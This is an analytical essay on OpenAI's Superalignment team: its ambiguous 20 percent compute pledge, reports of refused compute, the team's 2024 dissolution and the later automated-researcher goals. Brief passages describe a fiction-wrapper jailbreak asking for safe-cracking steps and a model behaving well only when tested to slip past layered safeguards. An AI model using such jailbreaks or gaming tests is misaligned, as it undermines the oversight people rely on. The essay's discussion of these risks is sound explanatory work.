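The words "to date" limit the pledge to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. That amount is fixed, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as the company buys more chips. Some public descriptions left out the cut-off date. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted a tweet by Leike that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20 percent of the compute power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds as if future purchases count.

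It is also unclear whether "secured" meant only the chips OpenAI was already using or included chips it had ordered. "Compute" is ambiguous too, since it can mean a number of machines or an amount of work. Reserving a fifth of the machines for four years would allow four times as much work as a fifth of what all the machines can do in one year.

OpenAI's announcement described the recipient of the compute in two ways. At the top, OpenAI said it was starting a new team and dedicating the compute "to this effort", which sounds like the team's work. Further down, it said the compute was for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet", but expected many teams to contribute. A reader could fairly conclude that the new team would get a large part of the compute, but OpenAI had not promised the team all of it.

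OpenAI also did not say when in the four years it would provide the compute. It could provide equal amounts each year, or very little until the end.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute in July 2023, making the pledge 20 units. Suppose also that it could use 100 units in the first year of the pledge and that its capacity then tripled every year. The table shows how many units OpenAI would owe each year under four readings of the pledge, with the share of that year's capacity in brackets.

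| Year | Capacity | A fifth of each year's capacity | A fifth of the 2023 machines, kept for four years | 20 units, spread evenly | 20 units, mostly at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 1 (1%) |
| 2 | 300 | 60 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 5 (1.7%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| 3 | 900 | 180 (20%) | 20 (2.2%) | 5 (0.6%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| 4 | 2,700 | 540 (20%) | 20 (0.7%) | 5 (0.2%) | 17 (0.6%) |
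| Total | 4,000 | 800 (20%) | 80 (2%) | 20 (0.5%) | 20 (0.5%) |

The most generous reading of the pledge requires forty times as much compute as the least generous. If OpenAI spread the 20 units evenly over the four years, it would keep the pledge even as alignment's share of its compute fell from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent. Waiting would make the pledge even easier to keep, because 20 units is a fifth of OpenAI's compute in the first year and less than 1 percent in the fourth.

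The tripling is an assumption, but OpenAI did expand very quickly. According to Lopatto (2026), Altman testified in 2026 that 2023 was "the beginning of the inflection", when it became clear that the company needed a lot more compute for research and its public models. In a later letter to OpenAI, Senator Elizabeth Warren put its spending commitments at roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years. Dollars don't convert neatly into compute, and commitments can change, but a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute would look very small next to what that much spending could buy.

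There was a reasonable argument for delivering the compute late, because Leike's plan needed most of it only once an automated researcher existed. His team had little to run at scale in 2023, so a fifth of OpenAI's chips might have sat idle that autumn. But under his rough timetable, the team would identify the right techniques by mid-2025, which required experiments in the early years. A late schedule would suit the plan only if OpenAI also met the team's smaller compute needs in the meantime.

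### Refused requests

The week after Leike resigned, Fortune published Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), in which six people familiar with the team's work said OpenAI had not met those needs. They said the team never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

OpenAI divided its compute among teams in a budget it reassessed every quarter. The Superalignment team got its share through this ordinary process, and received far less than the pledge had led people to expect. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra GPU capacity for new projects. The sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI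 did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

One source said the company had never settled how to calculate the 20 percent. The team that was supposed to use the compute didn't know whether to expect 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year, or perhaps 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. This must have made it hard to plan a four-year research programme.

"Nothing close to 20 percent" is weaker evidence of a broken pledge than it sounds, because the team existed for only ten months of the four years. If OpenAI had delivered the compute evenly over the four years, the team would have received only about 4 percent of the July 2023 stock by then.

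The refused requests are more damaging, because a company saving most of the compute for later could have granted small early requests as advances on what it owed. Kahn's sources said OpenAI turned them down, and one said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. No source described a reserve for the team or a date when its share would rise.

All six sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs, their shares in the company, or both. Kahn's article includes no internal budget figures. People close to a research team may also overestimate what it deserves, since most researchers want more GPUs. But the sources agreed on the main point, and Leike had said much the same under his own name when he resigned in May 2024, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that the work was getting harder.

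### The November 2023 board crisis

Leike said his team had run into difficulties over "the past few months". Five of Kahn's sources said access to compute got worse after a fight over who would run OpenAI.

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Altman as chief executive, claiming that he had not been "consistently candid" with it (Fortune, 2023). Sutskever, who co-led the Superalignment team, sat on the board and voted for the removal. The board chose him to tell Altman.

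OpenAI's staff rebelled. Three days after Altman's firing, Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in it and threatened to quit unless the board resigned, as Hetzner and Ivanova reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (2023). The company rehired Altman. Sutskever left the board, as did several of the other directors who had removed Altman.

More about the directors' reasons for removing Altman came out in 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, its main early funder. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had gathered evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He also thought his fellow directors had rushed the process and taken poor legal advice, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands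 by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Natasha McCauley, another director who had voted to remove Altman, spoke of lies and resistance to oversight in a video deposition, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). In these accounts, neither director gave the Superalignment team's compute as a reason.

The crisis still affected the team because Sutskever never came back to work at OpenAI after Altman's return, according to Kahn's sources. Some reports said he was leading the team remotely, but the sources denied this and said he had no access to its work. They thought he had been the only team member with enough influence at the company to win arguments over compute.

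One of the six disagreed about the timing and said the team had had trouble getting compute from the start. The two accounts may be compatible, since the shortage could have begun early and worsened later, but they suggest different explanations. If OpenAI had supplied the team reasonably well until November, Sutskever's loss of influence likely caused the shortage, and the team suffered for a quarrel that had little to do with its research. If the shortage began in July, OpenAI had promised a large amount of compute without arranging to deliver it.

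The lack of a method for calculating the 20 percent fits the second explanation better. OpenAI needed a method as soon as it made the pledge, four months before the board fired Altman, and the team apparently never got one. The crisis could still have made matters worse, because without an agreed number the team had to argue for its compute every quarter, and after November it had to do so without Sutskever.

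### OpenAI's answer to the Senate

Kahn's article reached Congress. On 22 July 2024 five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, sent Altman a letter with twelve questions about OpenAI's safety and employment practices (Senator Brian Schatz's office, 2024). They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of "its computing resources" to "research on AI safety". If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, the actual percentage.

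The senators cited both the 2023 announcement and Kahn's article, but their wording was looser than OpenAI's. They left out "secured to date" and the four years, and they asked about AI safety in general instead of superintelligence alignment. This made it easier for OpenAI to say yes. They asked for a percentage only if the answer was no, so saying yes also meant that OpenAI didn't have to give one.

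Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company would keep its promise to put 20 percent of its computing resources towards safety research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). In his letter, Kwon specified that the 20 percent referred to resources OpenAI "had secured" when it made the commitment, and wrote that OpenAI had always meant it for safety work across the company, not for one team.

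Altman restated the pledge the next day. In a post that NDTV reproduced, he wrote "as we said last july" and promised "at least 20% of the computing resources" for safety work throughout OpenAI.

Kwon was right that the compute was never reserved for the Superalignment team alone, since OpenAI had said that many teams would contribute. But those teams were meant to share the goal of aligning superintelligence, which the announcement had kept separate from the company's existing safety work on current models. Under the 2024 wording, OpenAI could count that existing work towards the pledge.

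This could make a big difference to how the pledged compute is used. In the second year of the invented example, OpenAI has 300 units of capacity and owes 5. Suppose it uses 3 units to scan ChatGPT conversations for abuse and 2 to test new products before release. Both are useful, but a company with a popular chatbot would have to do something like them anyway. Under the 2024 wording, OpenAI could count these 5 units as the year's full instalment, even if it had run no experiments on superintelligence.

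Taken literally, Altman's version was also more generous in one way. He said "the computing resources", with no cut-off date, which would mean a fifth of everything OpenAI has, or 60 units instead of 5 in the second year of the example. He probably did not mean to enlarge the pledge, because Kwon had referred to the compute that OpenAI had already secured, and Altman presented his post as a reminder of the old promise.

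Neither man said how much compute OpenAI had spent on safety so far. They could have answered most of Kahn's sources by giving that figure and defining what counted as safety. Without the figure, nobody outside the company could check Kwon's assurance that OpenAI was upholding the commitment.

### The report of 1 to 2 percent

A figure for the Superalignment team's share of OpenAI's computing power finally became public in April 2026. According to the technology newsletter Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation using internal documents found that the team received only around 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

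The summary is unclear on whether this was a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023 or of what it had later, which could be a much larger total. The detail about old hardware also makes the team's share of computing power uncertain. If 2 of every 100 chips went to the team, and the other 98 were three times as fast, the team had 2 percent of the chips but only about 0.7 percent of the computing power.

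If OpenAI owed the team a fifth of its compute at all times, 1 to 2 percent was a serious breach, between a twentieth and a tenth of what it owed. If it owed the team a fifth of its 2023 compute for four years, 1 to 2 percent was still a breach unless OpenAI's total compute had grown at least tenfold within ten months.

It is less clear whether OpenAI fell short if the pledge covered the fixed stock on an even schedule, which would have given the team the equivalent of 5 percent of the July 2023 stock per year. If the reported figure is a share of that stock, the team got less than half of what it was due. If it is a share of a growing total, OpenAI could have met the schedule only if its average capacity over those ten months was between two and a half and five times the July 2023 level. Such growth is possible but would have been very fast.

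The figure is consistent with a schedule that leaves most of the compute until the end. It matches the example Kahn's source gave, in which the team would get 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. But OpenAI disbanded the team in the first year, so the team could never receive the rest. Defending the company on this reading therefore also means accepting that the compute was not really for the team.

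If the pledge covered superintelligence alignment by any team, the figure cannot show whether OpenAI kept it, because it leaves out compute used by other teams. One team's share is even less useful for judging Altman's version, which covers all safety work at OpenAI. Tech Brew also quoted Altman telling the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". He was not discussing the pledge, but if safety-adjacent projects count towards the 20 percent, a large AI company could easily meet the target.

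Both press reports concern the Superalignment team, while OpenAI's defence concerns the whole company, so all of them could be true. OpenAI could have given the team very little compute and still used a fifth of its 2023 stock of compute for safety by July 2027. There is strong evidence that OpenAI failed to give its main alignment team what the announcement had led people to expect, but much weaker evidence that it broke the literal promise, mainly because the promise was so loose.

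### Compute and the team at the Musk trial

Several people who might have known the compute figures testified under oath at the trial in the spring of 2026. But the trial was about Musk's claim that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", ABC News reported.

Sutskever said the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term". WIRED's account of his roughly hour-long testimony doesn't mention the 20 percent compute pledge. OpenAI's side asked Rosie Campbell, who had worked on another OpenAI safety team, whether she understood that developing AI took massive amounts of compute. The Mendocino Voice reported that she agreed commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Its report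 of her testimony doesn't mention the pledge either.

Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety and security committee, gave the testimony closest to the company's 2024 position. He said that other teams were doing some of the Superalignment team's research and that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety (Lopatto and Field, 2026). That supports the claim that safety work was spread across the company, but the headcount doesn't show how much compute those people used, which is what the pledge was about.

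Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, tried to bring up the New Yorker's profile of Altman, apparently the investigation that produced the 1 to 2 percent figure. The judge quickly stopped him, according to Tech Brew. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI, but the case was not about whether OpenAI kept its compute pledge. The four years OpenAI gave itself end in July 2027.

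## The end of the Superalignment team and what replaced it, May 2024 to mid-2025

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months into its four-year plan. Both of the team's leaders resigned that week. According to a former colleague, nearly half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the long-term dangers of AI had left by late August. OpenAI said it was moving the research, not ending it. Its record over the next year partly supports this, although it stopped mentioning the automated alignment researcher in its main public statements on safety.

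### Five days in May

Sutskever announced on Tuesday 14 May that he was leaving OpenAI for a project he called "very personally meaningful". Leike announced his resignation on Wednesday and worked his last day on Thursday, according to CNN (2024), though Kahn dates the resignation to Friday. On Friday Leike gave his reasons in a series of posts on X, and OpenAI confirmed that it was breaking up the team. That same week, OpenAI announced GPT-4o, its most powerful model yet, and said the model would be free through ChatGPT.

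When Sutskever left, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial", and he endorsed Altman, Murati, the company's president Greg Brockman and Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2024). This doesn't fit well with what he later said about Altman at the Musk trial. Even at the time, praise from people leaving OpenAI was weak evidence. Kahn reported that the company's exit agreements allowed it to take back the vested shares of anyone who criticised it in public. Altman said that he hadn't known about this clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing the paperwork.

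Leike was much blunter. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quoted him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point". He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He thought OpenAI should spend far more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, resistance to attack, alignment and effects on society.

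Most of that list fell outside the Superalignment team's job, so Leike was complaining about the whole company's priorities as well as his own team's shortage of compute. He did not say that building an automated alignment researcher was a bad idea.

It is unclear whether OpenAI broke up the team because its leaders had left. The company told CNN that it had begun dissolving the team in the preceding weeks, which would put the decision before the resignations. Kahn reported that OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members only after Leike had left. Both accounts could be true if managers started making changes before they told most of the staff. If OpenAI's account is right, the breakup may have been one of the things Leike was unhappy about. But the earlier date comes only from OpenAI, which had an obvious reason to make the breakup look planned.

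### Altman and Brockman's reply

On Saturday 18 May, Altman and Brockman posted a joint answer to Leike, as Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported. They wrote that OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks and laid the foundations for releasing more capable systems safely, but acknowledged that "the future is going to be harder than the past". They gave GPT-4 as their example of safe release, saying OpenAI had kept improving the model's behaviour and its monitoring for abuse "in response to lessons learned from deployment", according to the full text reprinted in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*.

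They wrote that nobody could imagine every possible future scenario, so OpenAI needed "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step and world-class security. They said there was no proven playbook for reaching AGI and that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward".

This argument for iterative deployment only partly answers Leike. He had said OpenAI was not preparing for its future models, and Altman and Brockman responded by describing how well it had handled a current one. A tight feedback loop lets OpenAI correct reported mistakes sooner, but it had created the Superalignment team for models whose mistakes people might not recognise.

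Kahn read the reply as a move away from theoretical work on future models and towards testing the models OpenAI was developing. This is right about the testing but a little unfair to the Superalignment team, whose published work was almost entirely experimental. Altman and Brockman also named scalable oversight, one of the team's main subjects, among the "hard problems" OpenAI still had to solve. They didn't say what OpenAI's safety bar was for releasing systems that act on a user's behalf, and they didn't know when OpenAI would reach it, but they wrote that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".

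They did not mention superintelligence, the automated alignment researcher, the 2027 deadline or the 20 percent of compute. The last omission is odd, since Leike had complained about compute the day before.

### Who was left to do the research

OpenAI gave its superalignment work to John Schulman, one of its cofounders, and said the work would continue in its research unit, according to Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards*. On 28 May, the company announced a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board, and OpenAI (2024) listed Schulman among the members as Head of Alignment Science. He was a sensible choice because he had helped lead the team that refined the models behind ChatGPT and had written the August 2022 alignment strategy with Leike and Jeffrey Wu.

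Schulman left for Anthropic, a rival AI company, less than three months after OpenAI disbanded the team, as NBC DFW noted. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He also said OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Co-Founder John Schulman Joins Anthropic*. If so, he didn't leave over a lack of commitment to alignment. But the research had now lost three leaders since mid-May.

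OpenAI had also lost many of its safety researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI until April 2024, told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. Those who left included Collin Burns, whose group ran the weak-to-strong experiments, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who worked on solutions that a weaker model can check. Wu had left as well, so none of the three people who wrote OpenAI's 2022 alignment strategy still worked there.

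Kokotajlo was a critic of OpenAI and made his count from outside the company. His 30 people were not the same group as the 25 on the Superalignment team, so the two numbers don't show what share of that team left. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk", but Goldman's article includes no competing figure from OpenAI.

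Kokotajlo didn't think the departures were coordinated. He described them as "people sort of individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products, though he could not speak for everyone's reasons. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI. But he said some former Superalignment researchers who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. His account supports OpenAI's claim that the research continued, and is more convincing than the company's own.

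Goldman mentions that Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought AGI was decades away and its dangers were exaggerated. Prominent researchers with that view would have seen little reason to worry about the losses. But Goldman also points out that researchers worried about AGI had produced some of the best methods for controlling existing models. OpenAI's alignment team, for example, developed InstructGPT. So even a company that cared only about its current products would have had a reason to keep such people.

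### The case for merging the team

OpenAI said it had moved the research into other teams, and a spokesperson told CNN that the new structure would help it achieve its superalignment objectives. The company may instead have given up on its superalignment plan, or decided that learning from released models could serve the same purpose.

Aaron Holmes of The Information made a case for moving the team's members into OpenAI's other research groups. Several AI safety experts told him that keeping superalignment separate from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a problem all along, partly because it could create an "us-versus-them dynamic". OpenAI's history gives the argument some support. Leike's team had produced InstructGPT before it split from product work, and the separate Superalignment team then struggled to get compute. Its members might do better in groups that already had compute.

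One drawback of merging the teams is that a manager in charge of both alignment researchers and people preparing the next product has to choose between an experiment that might help in five years and one that would help at the next launch. A separate team can also lose out to product work, as the Superalignment team did, but that team had a well-known leader who could tell the public about it. A researcher on a large product team who gets no time for long-term work is much less likely to make the news.

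Holmes also thought critics had good reason to be skeptical, because the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman. Altman and three other directors, half of OpenAI's board, sat on the new safety committee.

### What the merged research produced

OpenAI's best evidence that the research had continued was deliberative alignment, a training method it published in December 2024. The method is for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI showed a model the company's written safety rules and had it reason about how they applied to a request. Another model graded the results. OpenAI then trained the model on the examples that scored well, with the rules removed from the prompt so that it would learn to recall them. Further training rewarded answers that followed the rules.

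Suppose a user asks for a scene in a novel where a burglar opens a particular brand of safe, with every step accurate. This kind of trick often worked on early versions of ChatGPT. A model that reasons about the rule can notice that the instructions would work just as well outside the novel, and write the scene without them.

In its March 2025 statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI described work of this kind as using o1's reasoning "to improve its own alignment". This resembles the Superalignment plan in that AI does much of the work and people don't have to write the example answers. But people wrote the rules and can usually tell when an answer breaks them, whereas the Superalignment team was meant to prepare for work that people could not judge. Deliberative alignment also teaches a model to follow rules, while the automated researcher would have looked for better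 ways to align models.

The merged research looks real but narrower. It suited a company about to release reasoning models, and it gave little information about how to supervise a system much smarter than its supervisors.

### Later teams with similar names

OpenAI also broke up its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. The team had studied whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI. Miles Brundage, the senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned to do independent policy work, and the company moved the rest of the team to other groups. Brundage said OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too much. He also said that neither the world nor any leading AI company was ready for AGI, and he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

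The team's economists went to OpenAI's new chief economist, and Brundage arranged to pass some projects to the Mission Alignment team. Altman had announced this team, led by Joshua Achiam, on 25 September 2024. Its purpose was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making sure AGI benefits everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, although its name suggests a successor to the Superalignment team. It had seven employees when OpenAI disbanded it and moved them elsewhere. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist". *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) covered the news on 12 February 2026, so the team lasted about sixteen months, six months longer than the Superalignment team.

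Neither team did the Superalignment team's research, so their disbanding is only indirect evidence about it. It does show that OpenAI often reorganizes, which makes the breakup of one team a poor guide to whether the company still values its subject. But frequent reorganization was an odd way to run a long-term programme, if OpenAI was committed to one. A four-year project needs somebody to remain responsible for it, and OpenAI kept removing the teams whose whole job was a long-term question.

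The Safety and Security Committee lasted longer. Its first task was to review OpenAI's safeguards within 90 days, while the company trained its next major model. Altman left the committee in September 2024, Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*. His departure allowed the committee to review the company's decisions somewhat more independently. It was still operating two years later, when Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, joined it, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). As an oversight body, the committee can recommend changes to how OpenAI makes its systems safe, but others still have to do the research.

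### The March 2025 statement

OpenAI's March 2025 statement gives much more detail than Altman and Brockman's reply about how the company hoped to make AI safe without a Superalignment team. Its first principle is to learn from releasing models. OpenAI wrote that if AI develops gradually, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It wanted to learn how to make its new reasoning models safe partly by watching people use them.

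The statement also contains a version of the idea behind Superalignment. OpenAI wanted safety methods that improve as models become more capable, and gave AI-written criticisms as an early example. It believed greater intelligence "can be harnessed to align superintelligence", but admitted this was "not yet proven". The table compares the statement with the July 2023 announcement and the reply to Leike.

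| Topic | July 2023 announcement | May 2024 reply | March 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated alignment researcher | The main goal | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, though AI may help align superintelligence |
| Deadline | Four years | None | None |
| Compute for alignment | 20 percent of the amount secured by then | Not mentioned | Spending more compute may help, with no amount given |
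| Scalable oversight | Part of the training method | A hard problem still to solve | A continuing focus |
| Learning from release | Work for other teams | The main evidence of OpenAI's safety record | A core principle |

OpenAI kept the methods but dropped the project of building a particular system by a particular date. In 2023 it had set a goal that outsiders could hold it to. By March 2025 it had replaced that goal with a belief about what AI might do, which it would revise as evidence came in. Stating a belief is more honest about the uncertainty, but it sets no target that OpenAI could miss.

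OpenAI also described "defense in depth", which means using several safeguards so that a problem gets through only if all of them miss it. If three safeguards each miss one problem in ten and fail independently, only one problem in a thousand gets past all three. If they share a weakness, the figure could be as high as one in ten. A model that could recognise tests might expose such a weakness by behaving well whenever it was tested. Adding safeguards therefore helps a lot with ordinary faults but may help much less with deception, which the Superalignment team's stress tests would have looked for.

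Critics of the statement mostly objected to its reliance on release. Robert Trager told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to be backing away from mathematical proofs of safety in favour of testing, and he found it strange to rely less on a useful tool. This would be a change, because Leike had hoped that mathematical guarantees would eventually be possible for superintelligence. But OpenAI wrote that future AI might help with formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification, which people had found impractical on a large scale.

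Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and frequent critic of OpenAI, called the statement "an excuse to dump stuff in the real world" without properly isolating and testing it. That goes too far, since the statement allowed for secure testing and restricted access. Hamza Chaudhry criticized it as "reckless experimenting on the public". Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, strongly disagreed with several of OpenAI's assumptions but thought the statement was mostly very good.

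OpenAI itself gave a better argument against using release as a substitute for Superalignment. It warned against assuming that current training would produce aligned systems by default, and wrote that lessons from earlier models were "useful but not definitive for future systems". Leike had made almost the same point in 2023, when he warned against reading too much into GPT-4's good behaviour. Learning from release had become OpenAI's public explanation of how it would make AI safe, but by the company's own account, such learning could not settle the question that the Superalignment team had been set up to answer.

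OpenAI therefore abandoned the team, its deadline and its central goal, but not the underlying idea. It went on studying oversight and using AI to help align AI, and in October 2025 it set target dates for an automated AI researcher. It probably wouldn't have set those dates if it had decided in 2024 that automating research was hopeless. More likely, OpenAI kept the parts of the plan that helped with its next models and left no one clearly responsible for the rest.

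### Leike takes the programme to Anthropic

Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May. He wrote that he was excited "to continue the superalignment mission", and that his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, according to Fortune (2024). He had worked on these subjects under the same names at OpenAI.

Leike had decided that OpenAI was the wrong place to combine commercial AI with alignment research, but he was not rejecting the combination itself, since Anthropic also sells access to its models. His move meant that the plan no longer depended on OpenAI, and Anthropic reported its own results in 2026. Schulman stayed at Anthropic for less time. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*, reported that by February 2025 Schulman was leaving for a start-up run by Murati, who had also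 left OpenAI.

### Safe Superintelligence and the "straight shot"

Sutskever's project was Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a company he founded in 2024. Unlike OpenAI, SSI planned to take a "straight shot" at superintelligence, working out of public view until the system was safe and mature, without releasing products first. By September 2024 it had raised $1 billion, or $100 million per employee, according to Fortune (2024).

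OpenAI argued that its products fund research. Sutskever replied, in effect, that products also use much of the compute they fund. The Decoder reported his argument that SSI could use a smaller amount of compute more efficiently because it didn't have to run commercial services for huge numbers of users. To illustrate with invented numbers, a large company that has 100 units of compute and needs 90 to build and run its products has 10 left for research, while a company with 15 units and no products can use all 15. SSI also hoped to stay out of the "rat race", the pressure to release something because competitors have.

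But a company with no product has no users to discover its mistakes, so SSI would have to find nearly all of them itself. It also gives the public no chance to get used to weaker versions of its AI, and it depends on investors who are willing to wait. SSI had raised $3 billion by late 2025, so funding was not yet an obvious problem.

Sutskever had softened his position by the time of his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, released on 25 November 2025. He discussed both the straight shot and how SSI's model would learn from deployment. Marketing AI Institute quoted him as saying that "even in the straight shot scenario, you would still do a gradual release". According to The Decoder, he thought this might be necessary to show society how powerful AI was, which could lead to regulation.

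In his farewell posts, Leike had urged OpenAI's staff to "learn to feel the AGI". Sutskever now said that this was very hard. According to Ojha's *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, Sutskever believed that people, governments and even AI researchers can't really imagine systems far beyond their experience. He expected competitors to start working together on safety and governments to step in once AI began to feel powerful. Ojha thought Sutskever had clearly moved towards gradual exposure over the previous year.

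This is a concession to OpenAI's argument that society needs time to adapt, and it is more persuasive coming from Sutskever, who had built a company around not releasing products. But he was not endorsing OpenAI's whole strategy. SSI could show people a powerful system in stages without first selling a chatbot for years. Sutskever's reason for showing it in stages was to change how people and governments behave, while OpenAI put more weight on finding and fixing faults in its models.

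His idea of superintelligence also complicates learning from release. He compared it to a "superintelligent 15-year-old", which would start with a great capacity to learn and pick up its skills on the job. If a system keeps learning after its release, a safety test shows only how it behaved on the day of the test. Two copies working for different employers could become quite different, and a fault in one might never appear in the other. Developers would have to keep testing the copies for as long as they were in use.

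## The automated researcher returns as OpenAI's main research goal, 2025 to 2026

In March 2025 OpenAI believed that AI could help align superintelligence, but it didn't say when. Seven months later, Altman said on a livestream that the company aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025). This researcher would work on AI in general, including alignment.

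OpenAI says it met the first target on time. By October 2026 its software could independently finish nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave it. There is much less evidence that the software could do the kind of alignment research the Superalignment team had in mind.

### The October 2025 targets

Altman was fairly cautious about the first date. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes him as saying only that "we think it is plausible" by September. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said on the same livestream that an automated AI researcher was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI". The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* called this OpenAI's first official timeline for AI research, though the Superalignment team had also worked to a deadline. A writer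 at The Information was struck by how specific the dates were and called automated research a "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that "according to our measurements" it now had its intern. The claim depends on OpenAI's definition of an intern, which is a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition is easy to meet in one respect, because "under human direction" allows a person to step in as often as necessary.

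Leike's earlier timetable had called for a human-level automated alignment researcher by mid-2026. Around that time, OpenAI had an automated system at the level of a research intern. It expected to have a full automated researcher about nine months after the 2023 plan's deadline for solving the whole alignment problem.

### One system for both jobs

OpenAI published two posts on 6 September. *Research acceleration* described how staff were using coding agents, which are language models that can write code, run it and use other software over many steps. The other post, *An Alien Mind* by Pachocki (2026), was an essay on the risks.

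Pachocki listed three "north stars" that he and Altman had set out earlier in a note called "Built to benefit everyone". The first was to build an automated AI researcher, work with it on the alignment problem, and find ways to keep people involved as AI improves itself. The others were to deliver the scientific and economic benefits of AI, and to give everyone a "personal AGI". TechRadar summarised the note's first goal simply as building an automated AI researcher, and reported that Pachocki and Altman did not want to automate everything.

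OpenAI wanted the automated researcher to make progress "on deep learning and alignment", and wrote that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". This plan differs from the 2023 plan in several ways.

| | July 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI would build | A roughly human-level alignment researcher | An AI researcher that can also work on alignment |
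| Deadline | Mid-2027, for aligning superintelligence | March 2028, for the researcher; none for alignment |
| Who was responsible | A new team with two named leaders | The research organisation, with no separate team |
| Compute for alignment | 20 percent of what OpenAI had secured | No reserved share |
| People's part | Reviewing the AI's research, with help from other AI | Setting priorities, judging results, and deciding whether to scale, pause or deploy |
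| Stated confidence | Optimism that a focused effort could solve the problem | No known safe route to full, aligned self-improvement |

The change from two systems to one is smaller than it looks, because Leike had always expected somebody to build a system good at machine learning research and saw his own job as making it trustworthy. By 2026, OpenAI had made building such a system a company goal.

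With a shared system, alignment researchers also get the best research agent as soon as anyone else at the company does, and they don't need to persuade managers to build a separate one for alignment work.

But it becomes much harder to see how much of OpenAI's research effort goes to alignment. Suppose OpenAI can run 1,000 copies of its researcher. It assigns 300 to oversight and 700 to making the next model more capable, then moves 250 from oversight to the next model in the month before a launch. OpenAI would not have disbanded a team or broken a pledge, and nobody outside would know about the change. In 2023 alignment had a named team and a promised amount of compute, so reporters could at least find out that the team wasn't getting that compute.

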